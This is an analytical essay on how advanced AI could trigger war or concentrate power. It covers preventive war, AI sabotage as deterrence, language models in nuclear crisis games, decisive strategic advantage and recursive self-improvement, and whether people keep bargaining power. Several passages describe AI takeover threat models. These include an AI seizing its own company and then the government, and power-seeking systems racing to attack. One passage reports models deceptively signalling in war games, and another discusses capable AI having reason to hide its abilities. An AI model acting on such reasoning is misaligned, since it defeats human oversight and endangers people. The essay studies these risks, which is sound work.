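The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use its new strength against Austria's interests in the Balkans. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but probably wouldn't have caused one by itself.

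Randall Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, notes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. He also claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and that declining democracies have instead made concessions, formed alliances or built up their own forces. That is reassuring if the declining power is the United States, but not if it is China. The claim also depends on what counts as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War*, which argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was one, lists Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as an earlier example, and Israel was a democracy.

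The early Cold War is probably the closest precedent for AI. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He wrote that Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. The United States never started that war, although the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew enormously. Powell uses the letter to illustrate another cause of war: a state may fight because staying armed forever would cost more. An AI race with no end in sight could tempt leaders to start a war for the same reason.

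### What AI would change

Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival might win an AI race, that the race might start a war, or that people might lose control of AI altogether. They regard the first two dangers as new versions of old problems. They expect a race to make war more likely by increasing uncertainty about the balance of power, raising fears that it is shifting, and speeding up the automation of warfare.

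Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they can't count AI that way, and tests of what it can do are often unreliable. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons. Two states could therefore both expect to win a war. A gradual takeoff gives intelligence agencies more time to work out how strong each side is, but that strength may keep changing.

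**Fear of being overtaken.** Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Even if these analysts are wrong, a government that believes them might be quick to attack in a crisis. Leaders act on the shift in power they expect, so the fear of a fast takeoff could start a war during a gradual one. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

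If weapons act faster than people can think, governments may let AI make more of the decisions. Several governments have said they will keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, called the "dead hand", and a weak state that is losing ground might want something similar. AI could make calmer decisions than a frightened president, but it could also miss something that any person would grasp, or be deceived by an enemy.

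Faster weapons can also make it more valuable to strike first. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a state that holds back gives the advantage to its rival. If war destroys 10% of the benefits and whichever side attacks first has a 56% chance of winning, each side needs more than half of the benefits to prefer peace, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, or even that they did in 1914, but he thinks such advantages leave less room for a deal when something else has already gone wrong.

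AI might also help states avoid war. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps make promises binding, which would remove the commitment problem. A rising state could also give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain territory too. By this logic, the American decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China could make China less likely to strike, although it could also help China in the AI race.

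Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended nearly the opposite in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not attack before the lead became decisive. His plan also requires China to trust a US promise to treat it well once the United States no longer has to, the kind of promise Rising couldn't make to Declining.

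### Would nuclear powers really fight over AI?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state reaches superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Fearon himself is more sceptical, and argued in a 2025 essay published by RAND that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from attackers with superintelligent AI. Other analysts think spies would quickly erase any lead.

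The model supports this scepticism. If war destroys more than about 23% of the benefits, a shift from 50% to 80% never makes fighting worthwhile, however sudden it is. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that. A deliberate attack therefore makes sense only if leaders think they can avoid nuclear retaliation, or if they expect to lose nearly everything by waiting.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for running computers. But disbelief is a poor long-term safeguard because it would fade as AI became more impressive.

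Leaders may also accept a risk of nuclear war when they would never accept the certainty of one, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose a government rates the harm from a war at 1,000 and the harm from doing nothing at 100. A threat that has a 5% chance of starting the war, and otherwise works, has an expected harm of only 50. A crisis over Taiwan could easily involve such threats, because Taiwan supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. This seems a more plausible route to war than a planned attack on China or the United States.

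### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state could also damage a rival's AI programme without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a deterrence plan on this. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that bids for AI dominance, escalating from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. If every leading state is vulnerable, none has much to gain from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

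In bargaining terms, the threat gives a rising state a reason to limit its own strength. It is also more believable than a threat of nuclear war because sabotage costs so much less. But that makes it more tempting to use. In Powell's model, if fighting destroys only 1% of the benefits, a sudden shift of little more than one percentage point is enough to cause it. (The model assumes that fighting settles the matter for good, which sabotage probably wouldn't.)

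Critics responded within weeks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work, and David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at how the plan would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme.

A government planning sabotage would find it hard to decide when to strike, because a bid for dominance may look much like any other training run. It might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. The target could also copy its AI to other sites and continue. If the saboteur then bombed the data centres, it would be attacking a nuclear power's territory, which is the kind of escalation the plan is supposed to prevent.

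Secrecy is another difficulty, much as it was for Japan in 1904. A state that knows how to disable a rival's computers can't prove it without revealing the flaw it would exploit, which the rival would then repair. If it keeps the flaw secret, the rival may not believe the threat. Nuclear powers could show that their bombs worked by testing them in public.

The plan might still work for a while if the leading AI projects remain large, visible and easy to damage. That would give states time to reach a more reliable agreement. But gradual progress makes it hard to say which step should count as a bid for dominance, and a rival could stay just below any ambiguous threshold.

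### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to see how AI would behave in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each controlling eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

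In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning to do something else. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in nearly every game, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

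These results are a good reason not to let such models control nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence about how likely a real war is. The models had only the information in the game, and no one would die if they chose badly. Their training text presumably included war novels and books on nuclear strategy, so they may have been writing the kind of story that fit the setting. Twenty-one games between three models are too few to separate a general tendency from the effects of one scenario and its rules. Without people playing the same games under the same conditions, nobody can say whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

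The games also left out the people who would normally decide whether to use a weapon. Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to put it in command, at least at first. We would learn more about the danger of AI advice from another kind of experiment than from another game between AIs. Officials would have ten minutes to make a decision, some with an AI adviser and some without.

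## The view that gradual growth can still end with one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of a transition like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that it could take over the world if it chose to. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff doubt that anyone could gain such a lead. They think no single project is likely to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and that its rivals could copy it or unite against it.

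### What a lead is worth

Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in the past 300 years, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, he argues, a lead of four months to three years should give about the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then.

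His comparison probably overstates the leader's advantage. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 and defeating everyone, but its army relied on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied.

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader this many times as capable as its rival:

2^(*L*/*T*)

A four-month lead is worth a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. (Capability has no natural unit. If it means the length of the tasks that AI can complete, a factor of 16 may not bring 16 times the military power.)

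### Why leads tend to shrink

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong. He had assumed that a lead measured in months would stay the same as progress sped up. That would be true if every project relied only on its own discoveries. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But a project gets most of its ideas from outside, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly while both cars speed up, so the lead in time shrinks.

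Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a month, so it is four months behind. If everyone's progress becomes four times faster, the rival gains 120 ideas a month and is only one month behind. This table shows what the original four-month lead amounts to once capability doubles every month.

| What happens to the lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Stays at four months | 16-fold |
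| Shrinks to two months | 4-fold |
| Shrinks to one month | 2-fold |

In the last row, the leader gains nothing from the faster progress, because its lead was already worth a factor of 2 at the start.

The leader gets far ahead only if it makes a large share of the progress itself and keeps it private. Suppose its capability doubles ten times during the takeoff. If 10% of that progress is private and rivals get only the rest, they double nine times and fall behind by a factor of 2. If 30% is private, they double seven times and fall behind by a factor of 8. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also accepted that such an advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is distributed.

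### Leaks, copies and alliances

Kokotajlo expected leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and hoard their discoveries while reading everyone else's. Investors already fund AI companies that make no profit, so these companies might not have to sell their best ideas. He also doubted that leaks would become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build its own atomic bomb.

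Britain tried something similar during the industrial revolution, with laws to keep its new technology from leaving the country. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy is much harder to keep secret than one project.

But even one project can reveal a lot to its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph made similar systems much easier to build. The graph showed how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. A company that sells access to its AI also lets rivals train their own systems on its answers.

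Laggards could ally against the leader by sharing their research and refusing to trade with it. Kokotajlo thought such alliances would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. This matters less if progress depends mainly on computing power, since allies can pool chips more easily than talent. He added that a successful alliance would just be another project that could win. But an alliance of twenty governments would spread control much more widely than a single company would.

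Rivals may also have different strengths. One could have the best hackers while another has the best robots, and conquering the world might require both. But sometimes one strength is enough, as in Assadi's example of a nuclear power that finds a way to block missiles before anyone else does.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the government from within, rather than go to war with the United States. It would use lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, perhaps after its own AI had taken over the company.

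### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Assadi puts Britain's share of world output at about 1% before the industrial revolution and about 15% after it. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems too high. When Britain went from 1% to 15%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That would still be an extraordinary share, but it assumes that other countries don't accelerate at the same time, and Assadi says they might.

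Forethought, a research organisation, looked at how a lead in AI could become economic dominance without a war. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth may then get faster as the economy gets larger. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.)

Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 units of output, don't trade, and have growth rates proportional to their output. At first the larger one grows 6% a year and the smaller one 4%. The larger one's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 69% after ten years and 93% after sixteen.

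Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow on its own, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. It estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold, less than Assadi's figures imply, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

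The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. If the United States led, competing American companies would want to sell AI advice to German factories, which would then build better robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort. It thinks the most likely route is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in a coup might also try.

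A single company would have a harder time. It would need to control more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that could build a copy of itself every month, it would pass that total in nine months. Forethought had estimated one copy a year for the period soon after AI can do nearly all human work, and at that rate the company would take almost nine years. Forethought later decided that faster copying was more plausible, because AI might already be far beyond human level by then.

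Even overwhelming wealth doesn't guarantee control. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but, because of its nuclear weapons, far more than a twentieth of its influence. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview about AI and nuclear weapons, explains that an attacker can't test a first strike on the real target, and even a strike that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would leave ten.

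### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. In June 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only 0.3 points apart.

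The count of leader changes makes the lead look less secure than it was. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts changes between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other, so the company held the lead for 194 days.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, scored 153.4. Both scores have margins of error several points wide, so seven months is only a rough estimate of the lag.

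If capability doubles every four months, a seven-week lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, and a seven-month lead about 3.4 times. These leads are much too small to suggest that anyone is about to take over the world. But the index mostly covers released models. If companies became more secretive, as Kokotajlo expected, their released models could still look similar in capability while one company pulled far ahead.

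A short lead can also be enough if an attack is quick. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems that both seek power. The first system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. If the second system is 49 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare a defence, the first wins if it can attack within 59 days. The length of the takeoff cancels out, provided both systems take equally long. A gradual takeoff therefore protects the second system only if it shortens the lag, makes attacks slower or makes defence faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, at least in cyberwarfare, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

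### Is AI research feeding on itself?

If AI did most of the research, more of the leader's progress would come from its own unreleased system. Rivals couldn't copy that progress by reading papers, so the lead would be more likely to last. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how close AI was to driving its own improvement.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They consider how much a 1% improvement in AI algorithms raises the rate at which researchers and AI find further improvements. Part of the effect is direct, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The rest comes from better AI doing more of the research. If both effects are in per cent, progress accelerates by itself only when

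direct effect + effect through better AI > 1

For example, suppose a 1% improvement speeds up discovery by 0.4% directly and by 0.3% through better AI. The total is 0.7%, so the growth rate falls. If the effect through AI rises to 0.8%, the total is 1.2% and growth accelerates.

Using rough data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of AI agents that write code, though it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

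The acceleration could also stall, because AI might lack good judgement about which experiments to run, or researchers might run short of data or computing power. Or AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. That would help the leader win the research race but give it much less power over other countries.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. He could be right even if no runaway acceleration follows, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, fully automated research can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not settle the dispute over runaway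 acceleration, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

If such a loop begins, it may begin in several places. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) lists work on self-improving AI at OpenAI and two newer companies, Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop. If several loops started within weeks of each other, a single winner would be less likely, unless a head start of a few weeks were enough to create a decisive lead.

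### If the contest is short

A future shaped by evolution becomes less likely, because a short contest leaves little time for selection and a winner could stop the competition by acting as a world government. But the race to become that winner would look more like Armstrong and colleagues' model, with its single enormous prize, than like a long market race that rewards careful firms. Rivals who expected one winner would also have more reason to attack the leader preemptively.

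Much would then depend on who won. Kokotajlo hoped that a project with well-aligned AI would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects rather than take over. He feared that an unaligned AI in the leading project would take over.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with many powerful AI systems for a similar reason. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned. Among a hundred systems, about ten should be aligned, and people might survive by allying with them. This works only if the systems don't all share the same flaw and don't destroy everyone in a war.

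A single human winner could be dangerous even if AI were perfectly obedient. Forethought notes that a small group could use such AI to run both the government and the economy, giving the group unprecedented control over the country. Everyone else would have to rely on the group's goodwill, or on whatever they could still withhold from it.

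## Do people keep bargaining power when they are no longer needed?

The six views differ on whether people keep bargaining power once AI can do their work, which traits competition among AI systems favours, whether rivals can hold back or agree on limits, and whether early failures lead people to change course in time.

Bargaining power comes from *leverage*, which is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do, if they fail to agree. Workers have leverage because they can strike, and taxpayers because a government can't run without money. If AI replaces both, as predicted in the gradual disempowerment argument, firms and governments will need some other reason to treat people well. Aydin Mohseni (2026) collects several such reasons in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* and argues that most of them fail.

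### Why people might stay well paid

One reason for hope is comparative advantage, the principle that producers do best by specializing in the work for which they give up the least value elsewhere. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but thinks most people could still have good jobs. Suppose AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by designing circuits. A human doctor produces $200 by seeing the same patient. The AI is five times better at the appointment, but using it there means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes more sense for the AI to design circuits and the doctor to see the patient.

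Smith thinks the argument would still hold if computing became cheaper, because a richer world would find more valuable things to do with it. But the argument only works if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do that, since human brains don't run on chips, but a shortage of energy or land would not. If owners could turn energy into more AI easily enough, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and human effort they took up had become worth more elsewhere.

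Smith therefore wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. That assumes people can still make governments act, which the pessimists doubt.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on either. The doctor in Smith's example can earn at most $200 for the appointment, because that is all it is worth. If AI drives up prices so far that she needs $300 per appointment to live on, she can't support herself even though she has a comparative advantage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* and *On comparative advantage and AGI* both make this objection, and the latter adds that nothing in economics ensures there are as many jobs as people who want them.

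Some customers want a person to do the work, however good the AI is. Sam Altman thinks humans have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people, and there are early signs of this preference. In a survey of small businesses reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% had gained customers who specifically wanted a person. Sport, entertainment and companionship will probably keep some human workers too.

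But these jobs may not be enough if AI firms own most of what people need. If the residents of an island earned their living by cutting each other's hair and imported all their food, they would still need something to sell to the mainland to pay for it.

People could also live on what they own. Hanson imagines them as something like retirees, drawing income from property protected by a law that all parties accept. Pensioners show that people can live comfortably long after employers stop needing them. However, pensioners can also vote, and the courts and police that enforce their claims are staffed by other people.

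Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that the systems gain more from repeated trade with people than from robbing them. Their argument does not cover the most capable systems, which might not need anything from people.

### What trade can protect

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Each side has a *payoff*, a number that measures how well it does. People's payoff depends on their share of the resources and on how productive AI makes that share. The AI's payoff depends on what it produces toward its own goal and, if it is at least partly aligned, on people's payoff too. Suppose for now that the AI isn't aligned at all, so its payoff doesn't depend on people's.

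The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It ranges from 0, where the AI can't produce anything without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything. But suppose sustaining the human labour that the AI uses takes a fifth of the resources. If the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and full support from human labour, it can produce 80 after handing over a fifth. It will agree to hand over that share only if it would produce less than 80 without people.

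| AI's independence | Output without people | Output after giving people a fifth | Can trade protect people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 85 | 80 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | No |

In general, a trade that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

independence < 1 − *m*

where *m* is either the share people need to match their old position or the share that sustains their work, whichever is larger. Here *m* is 0.2, so trade can protect people only while independence is below 0.8.

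This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If the AI became a thousand times as productive, every output in the table would be a thousand times larger and the answers would stay the same. Capability puts people at risk in this part of the model only if it also makes the AI more independent.

The condition also applies to Smith's argument about comparative advantage. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what AI can produce, so independence is below 1, but this protects them only if they add more than it costs to keep them.

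### Threats, hard bargains and chokepoints

An AI that doesn't need people might still give them resources to avoid a fight. If it produces 100 units of output, giving people a tenth of the resources would leave it with 90. It would rather do that than fight if people could destroy 15 units, since a fight would leave it with 85. If they could destroy only 5, it would rather fight and keep 95. Once the AI is fully independent, people therefore need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to get that share.

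This arrangement would be more like a protection racket than a partnership, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist. It would also get harder to sustain as the AI's output grew. If output reached 1,000 and people could still destroy only 15, they would be threatening 1.5% of it.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose the AI depends completely on people's work but can sustain it with a twentieth of the resources. If the AI bargains hard enough, and people would be even worse off without a deal, they will get only that twentieth, which is half of what they need to be as well off as before. People can therefore do better if their work takes more resources to sustain. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a good deal was possible in 62% of them, but that people got one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and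 aren't probabilities.

In the model, people get a larger share when several AI systems bid against each other for human help, though never more than the value of the help. Competition among people lowers their share. If the AI can get the same help from any of several groups, the groups undercut each other until none of them gets more than it would have without a deal.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something that AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite making up 5% of the population controls such an input. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, the elite stays better off than before AI until independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population already depends heavily on the AI's goodwill when independence is 0.5. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from his assumptions that the rest bargain more weakly and lose more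 in a dispute.

### What the model leaves open

Mohseni proves that these conditions follow from his setup, but he assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder, do people more harm in a dispute and suffer proportionally less itself. These assumptions are plausible, but new kinds of human work might keep appearing and prevent AI from ever becoming independent enough to matter.

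If the assumptions hold, people eventually lose their bargaining power and can stay better off than they were before only if the AI is aligned with them. How well aligned it must be depends on its goals. If more resources always help it achieve those goals, then as it becomes more capable, it could do more with each unit it leaves to people, and the required alignment approaches perfection. An AI with modest goals would need less alignment. Mohseni also accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could achieve its goals without taking anything from them.

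He thinks that once people have no leverage, laws protecting them only shift the problem to whoever enforces those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on whether that AI is aligned.

Competition among many AI firms may protect human property in a way that a model with a single AI leaves out. Firms that rely on property law to deal with each other might not want to make an exception for human property, for fear that their own would be next. But legal systems have made such exceptions before. American courts enforced contracts between settlers quite reliably while the settlers' government took land from Native Americans.

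People can stop the transition only while AI still depends on them, and they may want to if they expect worse terms later. Stopping can leave both sides worse off than a fair deal would, but it is hard for AI to commit to keeping such a deal once it no longer needs people. The same commitment problem can push a declining state into war. Mohseni recommends that people build something that binds AI to future terms while they can still stop the transition. He also warns against halting AI only because it is capable, since every capable system, even an aligned one, would then have a reason to hide what it could do.

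### Oil states

If AI remains an obedient tool, people bargain with the government or company that owns it. The pessimists expect that such institutions will drop their duties to people they no longer need, and that the institutions that do so will outcompete the rest. They need the second claim to explain why a well-meaning government couldn't keep looking after its citizens.

States funded by oil are a natural test of the first claim, because they can pay officials and soldiers without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East.

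Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had any oil, and found that growing reliance on resources didn't generally make them more autocratic. A country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This makes sense, since oil can't free a government from relying on taxpayers if somebody else gets the money, but it means the evidence covers only a few decades.

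*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, applies the comparison to governments that will get most of their revenue from AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has given many citizens jobs, subsidies and free health care. They have much less say over who governs them. The Gulf monarchies therefore suggest that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still treat them generously, but on its own terms. (The tax that the paper recommends would also make governments less dependent on workers, which is the condition it warns about.)

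Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that institutions built before oil revenue arrives can survive it, although Norway also kept taxing its citizens and still needed their work.

None of this supports the second claim. Oil states haven't displaced states that depend on taxpayers, and Venezuela's economy collapsed in the 2010s. But oil is a poor test of the claim, because a well's output doesn't depend much on how the government treats people in the capital. With AI, a government that spent less on its citizens could buy more data centres and grow faster.

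### Armies, strikes and the vote

War is a better test of competition between states, because the losers can disappear. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. For about a century, then, a great power that couldn't mobilise ordinary men was at a serious disadvantage.

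Many historians think conscription helped ordinary men win the vote. Swedish campaigners made the connection in the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". But conscription did not guarantee an equal vote. Prussia conscripted its men for generations while giving far more electoral weight to those who paid more tax. Nor was conscription necessary for winning the vote, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

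Strikes gave workers another kind of leverage. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argued that miners and railway workers won political concessions partly because they could cut off a country's coal. Oil needs fewer workers, and tankers can change course to avoid a strike. Mitchell's argument fits Mohseni's result about inputs that the other side can't get elsewhere. However, Sweden and Denmark also became democracies, though they mined little coal.

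Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a more general explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argued that elites who feared revolution could promise to share their wealth, but nobody would have believed the promise would outlast the unrest. Giving people the vote made it credible. If so, the vote was the kind of binding commitment that Mohseni wants people to secure from AI before their leverage runs out. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead in 2004 that Britain extended the vote partly because much of its elite expected to benefit, since a wider electorate would make politicians spend more on public goods, such as sanitation, and less on favours.

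The decline of mass armies is a more encouraging case. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the 1960s and 1970s, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. But both still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, so this is evidence only that rights can survive the loss of one source of bargaining power. No large state has yet stopped needing its people altogether, and none of these cases shows a state beating its rivals because it had dropped its duties to its own population.

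### Jobs in 2026

AI is spreading through firms quickly, but most of them still need about as many people as before. The share of American businesses using it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which relays surveys by the Census Bureau. Among firms with at least 250 staff, the average over recent surveys was 40.7%, according to Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). (Older figures are much lower, but the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so they aren't comparable.)

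For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

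The clearest sign of trouble is the fall in employment among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

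Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers reduced hiring rather than laying people off. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI.

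Results from other countries are mixed.

| Place | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Germany | Full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell 14% from late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose 1.8%. |
| European Union | From 2022 to 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for people aged 30 to 49. |
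| France | Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Firms that used AI heavily had no significant difference in total employment. |
| Canada | From 2022 to 2026, the youth hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. |

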